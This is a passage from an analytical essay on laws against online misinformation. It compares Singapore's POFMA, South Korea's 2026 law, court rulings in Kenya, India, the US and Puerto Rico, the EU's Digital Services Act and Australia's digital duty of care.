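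The court also held that a direction can stand if "an appreciable segment" of the audience would take the statement in the sense the minister objected to, even if another reading is also reasonable. The SDP had written about a rising *proportion*, which it told the court meant professionals' share of all layoffs, but the minister had corrected a claim about rising *numbers*. The Court of Appeal upheld the correction because enough readers would have understood the sentence that way. This rule has some merit, because a misleading post does harm through what readers take from it. But it means that a careful writer may have to label a post false because less careful readers misread it.

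The SDP did win one point. The minister had read "local" in one of its graphics as including permanent residents, but the court found that readers would have taken it to mean citizens only. Singapore Judiciary's *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* explains that the court therefore set aside part of the third direction. Because directions stay in force during an appeal, this part had been in effect for nearly 22 months, including during the 2020 general election.

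### Whom the law has corrected

POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases, with 146 correction directions to people who made statements and 39 to platforms. The government had never ordered an author to stop communicating a statement, or a platform to disable access to a particular falsehood, though the Act allows both. It had five times ordered internet providers to block sites. This is restrained compared with the prison terms for false news in other countries. Of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 concerned COVID-19.

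The orders' recipients are less varied than their topics. In *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), The Straits Times reviewed all 163 orders issued by June 2024. Three recipients accounted for 60 of them: the blogger Alex Tan with 27, The Online Citizen and its successor site with 21, and the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam with 12. Officials issued 20 corrections during the 2020 election campaign. Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, told the paper that falsehoods exist in many parts of the internet but that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists, which she thought reflected their influence.

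That may be right, and those people may also have made more false statements than others. But the design of the law would produce a similar list even if every correction were accurate. Only a minister can start the process, and a minister may do so to protect confidence in the government, among other interests. Members of the public can report a falsehood to the POFMA Office, but they can't obtain a correction of a minister's statement.

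Some of the corrections concern arguments about how Singapore is governed. In 2020 the government corrected a video by the historian Thum Ping Tjin about POFMA itself, as the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Directions* (2020) records. It later corrected an Australian academic's article that discussed a dispute over the house at 38 Oxley Road and the trial of an opposition leader, according to Singapore Law Watch's *East Asia Forum issued Pofma order over multiple false statements*.

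In March 2026 the law minister ordered The Online Citizen to correct claims about the appointment of the Attorney-General (Ministry of Law, *Issuance of Correction Direction*, 2026). This time the site also had to publish the correction in The Straits Times. Under the Act, the recipient pays the costs of complying. MDDI (2026) defended the print notice in a reply to a member of parliament, saying the site had received 25 directions in six years and had kept publishing falsehoods.

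Another direction followed three days later. The Online Citizen complied but objected in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that its article had drawn inferences from parliamentary answers and patterns of enforcement. Any such law has difficulty separating inferences from statements of fact. "The minister avoided the question because the answer was embarrassing" is partly a report of what happened and partly a guess about why, but a reasonable reader might take all of it as fact.

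### Speed, trust and belief

If speed is the main reason for the law, its record is mixed. Goh found that the most common gap between a post and an order was one day, but the average was 6.25 days. The law also works poorly against people whom the government can't identify or reach. Political scientist Chong Ja Ian recalled anonymous messages during the pandemic that blamed particular ethnic groups for spreading the virus, and the government had nobody to serve with an order. We, The Citizens' *WTC Wrap* (2026), a critical newsletter, makes a similar point that the organisers of foreign disinformation campaigns will not pay for newspaper notices.

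Singaporeans seem to believe the corrections. In a 2023 survey, RSIS asked 1,004 people about ten real cases, and in each case more than 80% said they believed the official clarification over the original post. More than half thought the law prevented falsehoods from spreading. Both figures are self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group that saw the posts without the clarifications, so it can't show how many people changed their minds because of the notices. In an earlier survey of about 2,000 people, also reported by Goh, only 39% were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information during the 2020 election, while 20% disagreed and the rest took no side.

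Trust in the source probably explains much of this. Lim and Perrault (2020) found in *Perceptions of News Sharing and Fake News in Singapore* that, among the main sources of news, people trusted government channels most and social media least. People are more likely to believe an official correction in such a country, but the same correction might achieve little where half the public distrusts the government.

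The underlying problem may also have been small. *Is this pofma?* (2020) examined a Singaporean Telegram group about COVID-19 and found that falsehoods the government had identified made up 0.05% of messages, mostly in posts where people asked whether the claim was true. This low share could mean the law was working, or that members were sceptical anyway. The study has no earlier period for comparison.

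### South Korea's 2026 law

South Korea's revised Information and Communications Network Act, which took effect on 7 July 2026, leaves less to ministers. Its background is the crisis of 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol briefly imposed martial law and defended it with unsubstantiated claims of election fraud that had circulated on YouTube. He lost office, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion, a ruling he has appealed. ABC News' *South Korean law targeting 'fake news' takes effect as journalists' raise concerns* (2026) reports that the liberal Democratic Party, which had failed to pass similar laws under earlier governments, passed this one in December 2025 while the conservative opposition boycotted the vote.

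The law covers information that is wholly or partly untrue, or that has been altered in a way that misleads people. Its best-known provision lets a court award up to five times the proven losses against news organisations and large online channels. A YouTuber qualifies as large by earning income from the channel, posting at least three videos in three months, and having 100,000 subscribers or averaging 100,000 views (Jung, 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law is in force*). The defendant must also have spread the falsehood deliberately and caused harm. The aim must be an unfair advantage, which can include political influence as well as money (Jung, 2026, *Korea's 'fake news' law set to redraw online speech rules*).

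Suppose a YouTuber who has 150,000 subscribers and earns money from the channel invents a food-poisoning outbreak at a restaurant to attract viewers, and the restaurant proves it lost 20 million won. A court could award up to 100 million won. If the YouTuber had believed the story, the multiplied damages would not apply.

This remedy is harder to use against the claims that prompted the law. The claim that an election was stolen may do great harm to a country, but no one can easily prove a personal loss from it unless the speaker accuses someone by name.

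The media regulator can also fine people up to 1 billion won (about $656,000) if they distribute information more than twice after a court has confirmed that it is false or manipulated. The court therefore rules before the regulator acts, whereas in Singapore the minister acts first and a court may rule afterward.

Platforms with more than a million daily users must take reports of false information and act on them, for example by removing a post or suspending an account. They must explain their decisions to both the complainant and the author, who then have six months to object. The Korea Media and Communications Commission, the regulator, cites this part of the law to deny that it is state censorship, since platforms, not the government, decide what is false. Australia's government defended its bill similarly. Korean platforms don't want to make these decisions. A source familiar with the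 messaging company Kakao told Jung that it "cannot realistically investigate the hidden motives behind each post", and both Kakao and the search company Naver plan to send difficult cases to an industry body.

Public-interest reporting is exempt from the multiplied damages if the outlet had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. Whether a report qualifies depends partly on whether it concerns a public figure, such as an election candidate, a party leader or the head of a large conglomerate. Despite the exemption, the Journalists Association of Korea warned of an "unavoidable chilling effect" from the mere prospect of repeated claims. A newspaper would still have to defend itself in a lawsuit before a court applied the exemption.

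Leaders of the conservative People Power Party protested in black masks the day before the law took effect, and a petition for repeal gathered more than 140,000 signatures in a month. A lawyer, Gong Won-jun, asked the Constitutional Court to declare one of the law's provisions unconstitutional. 홍 (2026) reported in the Segye Ilbo newspaper article *헌재, 가짜뉴스법 헌법소원 각하* that a panel dismissed the complaint at the preliminary stage on 21 July because it did not meet the filing requirements. The panel did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

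### Does survival show legitimacy?

A law can last because people accept it, or because its opponents have neither the votes to repeal it nor a court willing to strike it down. The People's Action Party has governed Singapore with large majorities since 1959, so there has never been a parliament that might repeal POFMA. South Korea's law passed despite a boycott because the Democratic Party had enough seats.

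The courts' approval of POFMA is also weaker evidence for the law than it seems. Singapore's constitution lets Parliament restrict speech where Parliament considers it "necessary or expedient", a much easier test to meet than the strict necessity that Article 19 requires. The Court of Appeal held that a correction direction doesn't restrict free speech at all, because the recipient can go on speaking. Singapore's courts review fairly closely whether a statement is false, but they give little scrutiny to whether the government should have intervened.

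Few recipients challenge their directions in court. MDDI points out that The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages challenged only three of theirs and lost each time. The small number of challenges could mean that most of the corrections were right, or that litigation costs more than posting a notice. We, The Citizens argues that most people and organisations can't afford to go to court. Alton Chua, an information scientist, told The Straits Times that the government had used the law in a calibrated way, but that it was hard to tell whether academics had been spared by the law or had censored themselves.

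Some evidence suggests that Singaporeans accept the system as a whole. Lim and Cheow (2024), in *IPS Forum on Singaporeans' Political Attitudes 2024*, report that satisfaction with the country's democracy has stayed at about 3 on a 4-point scale since 2010. Together with the high belief in official clarifications, this suggests that POFMA has some legitimacy with the general public, and not only the backing of a secure majority. Its legitimacy is harder to establish among the opposition parties and independent media that receive the orders. The SDP and The Online Citizen have complied while publicly rejecting the verdicts.

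A change of government would test the law's legitimacy better than any of these surveys. South Korea's presidency has passed between liberals and conservatives several times since the 1990s, so the People Power Party may one day inherit the law it boycotted. If it kept the law, and liberals accepted rulings against their own YouTubers, that would be good evidence that the law is legitimate.

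## The case against an official judge of truth

Malaysia's government changed hands a month after parliament passed a misinformation law. The Anti-Fake News Act of April 2018 allowed up to six years in prison for spreading news that was wholly or partly false. The first person convicted was a Danish visitor who said in a video that police took 50 minutes to reach a shooting. The police said they took eight. Police also investigated the opposition leader, Mahathir Mohamad, for alleging that someone had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the general election, and his coalition repealed the Act in 2019, after the upper house had blocked a first attempt. In 2021 another prime minister, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had sat in the cabinet that repealed it, used emergency powers to create a similar offence for false news about COVID-19.

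Muhyiddin's reversal suggests that politicians dislike this power most when somebody else holds it. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the power, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Critics raise several separate objections, and a law can meet one of them and still fail another.

### Vague terms

Kenya's Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 contained two false-news offences. Section 22 applied to people who intentionally published false or misleading data and passed it off as true. Section 23 applied to false information that caused panic, chaos or violence, or was likely to damage someone's reputation. The maximum prison terms were two years for the first offence and ten years for the second, according to *Kenya* (2026), a statement by ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that took part in the case against the Act.

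The Bloggers Association of Kenya challenged 26 of the Act's provisions in 2018. A High Court judge upheld them all, but on 6 March 2026 the Court of Appeal struck down sections 22 and 23. *Court invalidates law giving police a blank cheque to hunt online liars* (Muthoni, 2026) reports that the judges compared the sections to "unguided missiles" that would hit people who forwarded a message without knowing it was false. They also objected that the sections covered satire, opinion and journalists' mistakes.

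Section 22 required intent, which should protect someone who forwarded a false message believing it was true. But a prosecutor could argue that the person only had to intend to publish the message, whether or not they knew it was false. Someone under arrest would have had to wait for a court to decide which reading was right.

Parliament could fix most of this by redrafting the law to exempt satire, require knowledge that the statement was false and define the harm. But the judges also made a much broader claim. They wrote of "a world without universal truths or falsities" and concluded that "false information is better than no information at all". If there were no truths or falsities, no court could convict a witness of perjury. In Muthoni's account, the judges cited Galileo as a man who suffered for saying that the earth was round. This is a mistake that anyone can check, since the Inquisition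 tried him for teaching that the earth moves around the sun.

Harrison Mumia, who chairs the Atheist Society of Kenya, was among those who stood to benefit from the ruling. Prosecutors had charged him over social media posts that allegedly depicted President William Ruto as dead. It is easy to establish whether a president is alive. Under a narrower law, the court would also have had to consider whether anyone was likely to believe the posts, and what harm would follow if they did.

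Canada's Supreme Court had reached a similar result in 1992. In *R v Zundel*, it overturned, by four votes to three, the conviction of Ernst Zundel, who had published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. The offence was knowingly publishing false news likely to injure "a public interest". The majority accepted that the Holocaust happened, but objected that "a public interest" could mean almost anything, so the offence threatened far more speech than any real danger justified.

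The Kenyan ruling may not last. Prosecutors filed an appeal in April 2026, arguing that the judgment had left a "legal vacuum" around false publications. On 17 July, the Supreme Court of Kenya allowed the Speaker of the National Assembly to file a late appeal as well, in *Speaker, National Assembly v Bloggers Association of Kenya (BAKE)* (2026). The court did not consider the offences themselves at that stage.

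### A government judging claims about itself

A tighter definition of misinformation doesn't change who applies it. In April 2023 India's central government amended its internet rules to create its own fact-check unit. Platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host anything about "any business of the Central Government" that the unit identified as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that ignored the unit risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for its users' posts. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others sued.

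Two judges of the Bombay High Court disagreed about the amendment in January 2024. A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie that September in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* (2024), ruling the amendment unconstitutional. He agreed with Justice G. S. Patel that its terms were vague. He also refused to save it by reading it narrowly or by accepting the government's offer to limit its use.

If a newspaper had reported that a government hospital ran out of oxygen and the health ministry had denied it, the unit would have had to choose between the newspaper and its own employer. The government argued that it was best placed to know the truth about its affairs. Patel answered that the same is true of every citizen and organisation, as Anmol Jain recounts in Verfassungsblog's *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (2024). A company also knows its own accounts best, but that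 doesn't entitle it to delete what others write about them.

The procedure made this worse. According to Chandurkar's opinion in the Bombay High Court case *Kunal Kamra vs Union of India* (2024), Patel found that the unit did not have to hear the author or give reasons for its decision. Patel also denied that freedom of speech includes a "right to the truth" that the government can enforce by suppressing falsehoods. India's constitution lists eight grounds for restricting speech, such as public order and defamation, but falsity is not one of them.

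Justice Neela Gokhale, who would have upheld the rule, thought the challengers were complaining about abuses that had not happened. She pointed to deepfakes and to how readily people believe false reports, and held that the state had a duty to help citizens make informed decisions. In her view, the unit would only identify false information, and a platform that disagreed could leave the post up and defend itself in court. Kartik Kalra's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) notes Patel's reply that no platform had gone to court even to challenge the rule itself. A platform has little reason to risk its safe harbour for one user's post.

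Gokhale was right that the fact-check unit had no record of bias. The Supreme Court suspended it in March 2024, before it could develop one. But courts routinely disqualify judges who have a stake in a case without waiting for them to act unfairly, and the unit had a stake in every case it would have judged. This objection doesn't apply to an independent court or an election commission that politicians can't dismiss.

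The Indian government appealed. On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case before three judges but refused to suspend the Bombay ruling in the meantime, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*. The Chief Justice called some platforms dangerous and asked for clear guidelines, as Bawa (2026) reports in *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*. When the challengers asked who would decide what was fake, the government answered, "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*.

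The appeal was still pending in the summer of 2026, when the government asked the court to hear it with four challenges to Sahyog, according to The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*. Sahyog is a different takedown system, a portal that sends officials' removal notices to platforms. Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on 22 July the Supreme Court paused those four cases in the lower courts. Jain had warned in 2024 that the Bombay judges were leaving this route to takedowns open. He thought they should have asked whether the government may order removals at all without safeguards such as written reasons, whatever it calls the content.

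In the United States, public suspicion of official judges of truth helped bring down a government board that had no power to rule on what was true. The Department of Homeland Security announced the Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022 to coordinate the department's work on disinformation. The board could not order anyone to remove a post, but its name was ominous and the department explained its job poorly. Critics soon called it a "Ministry of Truth". The department paused the board after three weeks and dissolved it in August.

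### Lies about easily checked facts

Some false claims are so easy to check that an official could hardly get them wrong. The US Supreme Court considered one in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest US military decoration. He had never served. A federal law, the Stolen Valor Act, made his lie a crime even if it gained him nothing and hurt nobody.

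Six of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, for two reasons. Four held that the First Amendment's protection of speech has no general exception for false statements. They applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and limits no more speech than necessary. They worried that if the government could punish a lie merely for being a lie, there would be no clear limit to the subjects it could police.

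Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would keep strict scrutiny for laws about false statements on philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences, the arts and similar subjects, where a mistaken official could easily punish something true or useful. For "easily verifiable facts" he would apply a more lenient test that weighs the harm to speech against the law's benefits. The Stolen Valor Act still failed that test, because Congress could have achieved much the same with a narrower law.

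Breyer's distinction helps separate facts that a register can settle, such as who holds a medal, from questions that no register can, such as whether closing schools did more harm than good. It works less well for a claim that is both checkable and political, such as a false statement about how many votes a candidate received. Breyer was warier of laws that apply in politics, since a prosecutor might pursue only one side's lies. Judging each statement accurately wouldn't prevent that.

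### Puerto Rico's false-alarm law

The most detailed recent application of *Alvarez* is *Rodríguez-Cotto v. González-Colón*. On 4 August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld an order blocking a Puerto Rican law that two investigative journalists had challenged. The law made it a crime to knowingly raise a false alarm about an imminent catastrophe during an emergency declared by the governor. It also covered knowingly false notices that put people at "imminent risk" or endangered property. The penalty was up to six months in jail and a $5,000 fine, or three years in prison if the damage exceeded $10,000.

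Puerto Rico first argued, relying on earlier criminal defamation cases, that the Constitution doesn't protect deliberate lies. The court replied that those cases involved harm to someone's reputation, and that no similar exception covers all knowing falsehoods.

The court next considered whether the law depended on the content of speech, since laws that do usually face strict scrutiny. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight doesn't depend on content, because a police officer can enforce it without understanding what is said. Puerto Rico argued that its law didn't either, because it depended on whether a statement took the form of a warning or created a danger. But an official couldn't tell whether someone had broken the law without examining what the person said and deciding whether it was true. The court therefore held that a test of falsity is inherently a test of content. The law also depended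 on content in two other ways, because it covered only one subject, catastrophes, and applied based on how speech affected listeners.

Breyer's more lenient test couldn't help Puerto Rico, because many claims in an emergency are not easily verifiable. The court's examples were how well masks worked during the COVID-19 pandemic and how much damage a storm still offshore would do.

Applying strict scrutiny, the court accepted that protecting people in an emergency was an important aim. It then compared the law with narrower American rules against hoaxes, including one in the Model Penal Code, a template that legislatures borrow from, and another that applies to broadcasters.

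| Rule | Required link to harm | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico's law | "Imminent risk" to people, or danger to property; no actual harm needed | Applies only in an emergency declared by the governor |
| Model Penal Code | Speaker knows the report is likely to cause an evacuation, public inconvenience or alarm | Covers warnings of a bombing, another crime or a catastrophe |
| Federal broadcast hoax rule | Substantial public harm is foreseeable, and the broadcast directly causes it | Exempts programmes with a suitable disclaimer that they are fiction |
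| Federal hoax statute | People may reasonably believe the information | Covers only specified federal crimes and certain claims about the armed forces |

Puerto Rico's law didn't define "risk" or require that anyone be likely to believe the statement. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that prosecutors could decide whether to charge a humorist who announced that King Kong and Godzilla were coming to destroy the island. The law applied only during emergencies, but governors had declared at least four since 2017, and the one for COVID-19 lasted three years.

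Puerto Rico also had no evidence that the false statements it wanted to punish had endangered anyone. The court said the law would probably have failed even a more lenient test.

This last finding is about what the government proved in one case. False alarms may well hurt people in disasters, and a government that documented the harm and copied the broadcast hoax rule would have a much better chance in court. The ruling is therefore strong evidence against Puerto Rico's wording but weaker evidence against false-alarm laws in general. Legislators would find it harder to write a law that avoids the court's reasoning about content, because that reasoning applies to any misinformation law.

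### When expert views change

The court's mask example resembles Australia's change of advice in 2020. Such reversals are more likely in emergencies, which is also when governments most want to stop rumours. Officials must then either guess or let the rumour spread while they wait for good evidence.

Sometimes the government's own figures are wrong. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, officials reported 64 deaths. Sandra Rodríguez-Cotto, one of the two journalists in the case, questioned that number, and the government accused her of exaggerating. Five advocacy groups recount this in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2025) and say 1,427 deaths were later substantiated. Puerto Rico's government afterwards adopted an estimate of 2,975. If it had been able to prosecute false alarms based on its first count, Rodríguez-Cotto would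 have risked prosecution even though she was right to question it.

The law's defenders could answer that it punished only knowing lies, and that Rodríguez-Cotto believed what she wrote. Her belief should have protected her at a trial, but it might not have prevented an arrest, since an official who is sure of the figures may assume that anyone who disputes them is lying.

This objection is weak for long-settled questions, such as whether the earth is flat, because there is almost no risk that new evidence will prove an official wrong. But few governments pass emergency laws to deal with claims like that, and a law limited to settled questions would miss most of the rumours that worry them.

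### Chilling effects

A law against falsehoods can also suppress true statements without any case reaching a judge. Breyer warned in *Alvarez* that the threat of prosecution "can inhibit the speaker from making true statements". For example, a reporter might be 90% sure that a hospital has hidden several deaths, but fear that if the story is wrong, a prosecutor will claim the error was deliberate. If the reporter drops the story, the public probably misses something it should have known. Breyer thought punishing only deliberate lies reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

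Chilling effects are difficult to measure because they are things people didn't say. Courts mostly infer them from a law's penalties and wording. Chandurkar found that India's rule would have a chilling effect on platforms, but the unit didn't operate long enough for anyone to count deleted posts. The two Puerto Rican journalists published many articles criticising the government during the pandemic, so fear evidently didn't silence them. They may have been braver than most, and they had lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union.

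Records of enforcement are better evidence, since people can see what happened to others. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation brief, Egyptian authorities fined the news site Masr El-Arabiya for publishing a translation of a New York Times report about irregularities in a presidential election, and detained its editor for more than two years. Other Egyptian editors would reasonably conclude that even republishing a major foreign newspaper's reporting was unsafe.

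Muthoki Mumo of the Committee to Protect Journalists says powerful people in Kenya "widely misused" sections 22 and 23 of the cybercrimes law to suppress unfavourable reporting (*Kenya court strikes down ‘fake news’ sections of cyber law*, 2026). Charges over online speech rose sharply in the years before the court struck down those sections. NTV Kenya's *Court quashes sections of cybercrimes law used against bloggers, activists* notes that smartphones and internet access were spreading at the same time, so part of the increase may reflect more people posting.

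The fear of arrest remained after the false-news offences were struck down, because the Court of Appeal upheld section 27, on "cyber harassment". This section allows up to ten years in prison for a message that "detrimentally affects" its recipient. Police have arrested journalists under it several times. In February 2026 the authorities charged one, Peter Maseke Mwita, over what CPJ describes as a mistaken WhatsApp message. Section 27 doesn't require the message to be false, so a government that loses the power to judge truth may still have other ways to prosecute its critics. In July 2026 the Kenyan High Court also struck down a government committee's power to block websites, according to ARTICLE 19's *Court Strikes Down Unconstitutional Provisions of Kenya’s Cybercrimes Amendment Act* (2026).

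### Answering a falsehood instead of punishing it

Judges who reject these laws usually recommend counter-speech, which means answering a false statement with a true one. In *Alvarez*, four justices suggested that the government could publish an online list of medal winners so that anyone could expose an impostor. Patel observed that the Indian state has "the biggest megaphone and the loudest voice", and wanted it to compete with other versions of events instead of deleting them.

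The First Circuit judges made the same argument about masks. If people claimed that masks didn't work, the government could explain the benefits of wearing them. Puerto Rico had replied that "the damage is done" once false information is out, but offered no evidence. The government had the burden of proof, so the journalists didn't have to show that counter-speech works, and the court did not find that it does.

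Replying to false statements may not always work. A reply may come too late, as it did with the Southport rumours, and people may ignore a government that lied to them in the last crisis. The court accepted that some false statements might cause harm before anyone could answer them. A fake evacuation order during a hurricane, for example, could put people on a flooding road within minutes, but Puerto Rico's law was not limited to such cases.

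Counter-speech does less damage than prosecution or deletion when the government is wrong. If health officials had answered a mask advocate in March 2020, readers could still have seen both arguments and changed their minds later. Prosecuting the advocate or deleting the post would have made the better argument harder to find. Singapore's correction notices keep some of this advantage because the original post stays up.

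### Fraud, defamation and perjury

Courts already judge whether people have told the truth, such as when a car dealer is accused of lying about a mileage reading. A defender of misinformation laws can fairly ask why a judge can't also decide whether a blogger lied about an epidemic.

Laws against fraud, defamation and perjury require more than proof of a lie. A buyer who sues for fraud must also show that they relied on the lie and lost something as a result. A person who sues for defamation must show that the statement was about them and damaged their reputation. Perjury is limited to statements under oath that matter to an official proceeding. Breyer called these "limitations of context, requirements of proof of injury, and the like", and he accepted laws that contained them. These limits exclude most political arguments, since most false political claims don't cheat or defame an identifiable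 person.

The decision-maker is also different, because a court hears both sides before it decides, has to explain its decision, and usually has no stake in the answer. Cases under Puerto Rico's law would also have gone to court, so having a judge decide is not enough to make a law acceptable. India's fact-check unit offered neither a hearing nor a narrow definition of harm.

After the Supreme Court struck down the Stolen Valor Act in *Alvarez*, Congress passed a new version in 2013 that follows these limits. Lying about a medal is now a crime only if the liar is trying to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit. A prosecutor can charge a man who invents a medal to get a veterans' benefit, but not one who does it only to impress people at a meeting.

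Ordinary law can settle a contested political fact when a false claim has a specific victim. After the 2020 US election, Fox News broadcast claims that the voting-machine company Dominion had rigged the result, and Dominion sued for defamation. In March 2023 a Delaware judge ruled that the statements about the company were false, and the following month Fox agreed to pay $787.5 million. The judge did not have to rule on everything people believed about the election, and nobody faced a penalty for repeating a theory about it at home.

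Old laws can still be dangerous if they lack the right limits. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation brief, Puerto Rican officials once prosecuted a newspaper reporter for criminal libel over articles about police corruption and threatened to prosecute another. Kenya's High Court struck down criminal defamation in 2017. A civil claim for damages is usually less frightening than prison. ICJ Kenya's *Court of Appeal declares sections of Cybercrimes Act unconstitutional* (2026) lists civil defamation among the reasons the Court of Appeal thought Kenya could do without sections 22 and 23. Another reason was the National Cohesion and Integration Act, which the judges said already covered what the two sections were meant to punish.

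Kenyan prosecutors don't think existing law is enough, and they have a point. Defamation law can't do much about a false claim that a new vaccine causes infertility, because the claim may not name anyone and the harm may come slowly, through thousands of decisions not to vaccinate. Fraud law would apply only if someone were selling something. But without a specific victim or a quick, traceable injury, a court would have little to rely on except its own view of whether the claim was true. With a new vaccine, the evidence on that question might still be incomplete.

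## The case for regulating platforms' systems instead of false claims

A vaccine rumour may have no victim who could sue, but it often reaches millions of people through software that a company designed and can change. Supporters of systems regulation want the law to apply to that software rather than to the rumour.

In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company said that such forwarding then fell by 70%. Nobody had to check whether the messages were true. The limit presumably slowed some true warnings too, which is a real drawback, but it applied equally to every political camp.

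A systems law requires companies to study and reduce the risks their designs create, publish data that outsiders can check, and give users a way to contest decisions. Michael Davis, a legal researcher writing for UTS (2026), argues that platforms are clearly responsible for their own algorithms and data collection, and that rules about these can prevent harm. He adds that such rules can avoid some of the free-speech problems of laws that require companies to remove content.

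### How the EU treats disinformation

The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Other EU and national laws, not the DSA, determine what content is illegal, and much disinformation is lawful under them.

The Act treats disinformation as a systemic risk, meaning one that comes from how a large service works or how people use it. Every year, a company must assess its service's effects, including those on elections, public debate, public security and public health. Under the Act's preamble, companies should pay attention to how people use their services to spread misleading content, including disinformation. A company that finds a serious risk must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it, such as changing how it recommends posts.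 Independent auditors check the company's compliance, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

Regulators can investigate a platform's systems without ruling on whether anyone's claims are true, as a Romanian case shows. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after a little-known candidate, helped by a TikTok campaign, won the first round. The European Commission then opened an investigation into TikTok's recommendation system, its handling of coordinated fake activity and its policies on political advertising.

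The DSA also gives users procedural rights that Australia's 2024 bill would have left to later rules. A platform must give reasons when it removes or demotes a post for being illegal or against its terms. The user can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform.

A separate code of conduct contains more detailed promises about disinformation, and also covers misinformation. It began as a voluntary code in 2018 and has been part of the DSA's system since July 2025. Companies that sign it choose among commitments to cut off advertising money from sites that spread disinformation, label political adverts, act against fake accounts, share data with researchers and work with fact-checkers. Auditors now check whether the largest platforms have kept the commitments they chose.

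Joining the code is still voluntary, but companies are under some pressure to do so. Keeping to the code can help a company show that it has reduced its risks, and the DSA's preamble says that the Commission may take into account an unexplained refusal to participate. The pressure has had limited effect. X left the code in 2023, and in January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube's ranking.

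### Enforcement and the American response

The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for three breaches. X sold blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity, its archive of adverts was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The Commission could establish these breaches without judging whether any post was true.

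In a harder part of the X investigation, the Commission has been examining since December 2023 whether X does enough against "information manipulation", including through Community Notes, the corrections that users write and rate. The December 2025 fine did not decide that question.

In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation of X over its AI model Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as endless scrolling. These cases also concern design and illegal images more than false claims.

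The US government nevertheless calls the DSA censorship. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine on X an attack on American platforms and the American people. Later in December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the DSA, and the others led groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

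Breton's earlier letter to Elon Musk gave critics a better argument than the fine did. In August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump on X, Breton wrote to him about X's duty to limit the spread of harmful content. The Commission said he had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president. Although the law regulates systems, it still allowed a senior official to put pressure on a platform over a particular political conversation. The risk is greater because the Commission is a political body as well as a regulator.

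### Australia's Digital Duty of Care

Australia's Labor government announced a digital duty of care in November 2024, the month it withdrew its misinformation bill. In *New Duty of Care obligations on platforms will keep Australians safer online*, the government said the duty would be in line with British and European approaches. Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026, and Reuters reports that it takes effect in a year.

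The September draft, Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), required services to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". A service would have had to weigh how likely and how serious a harm was against the cost of preventing it and the effect on users' privacy. Two lists largely defined what "safe" meant:

- For everyone, the harms included child sexual abuse material, threats of violence, support for terrorist organisations, and encouragement of suicide or crime.
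- For children, they also included pornography, bullying, encouragement of disordered eating, and content promoting hostility towards women.

The draft also treated some designs as harmful in themselves. For children under 16, social media services would have had to turn off endless feeds, personalised recommendations, counts of views or followers, and disappearing posts. Adults got less protection from these designs. The law as passed requires annual written risk assessments and lets users opt out of algorithmic feeds, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

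The law also covers AI chatbots, games and apps, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). A chatbot company would therefore have to take reasonable steps to stop its product from encouraging suicide. But giving a user the wrong election date does not fit any of the listed harms.

The Greens, who had helped stop the 2024 bill, supplied the votes this time. They had asked for a duty of care in 2024, and in 2026 they negotiated a stronger one. The maximum fine rose from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue, which for Meta could be around A$10 billion, according to The Queenslander's *Social media overhaul poised to pass as deal reached* (2026). The deal also lets people sue platforms for harm and provides for an independent ombudsman, according to The Point's *Big Tech faces billion-dollar fines and lawsuits under sweeping safety reforms* (2026). The bill passed the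 Senate by 36 votes to 23 and the House by 97 to 43.

The conservative opposition voted against the bill. Opposition leader Angus Taylor called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador said that vague harms and large fines would push platforms to censor lawful speech. These complaints resemble those made against the 2024 bill, even though the new law doesn't depend on anyone judging what is false.

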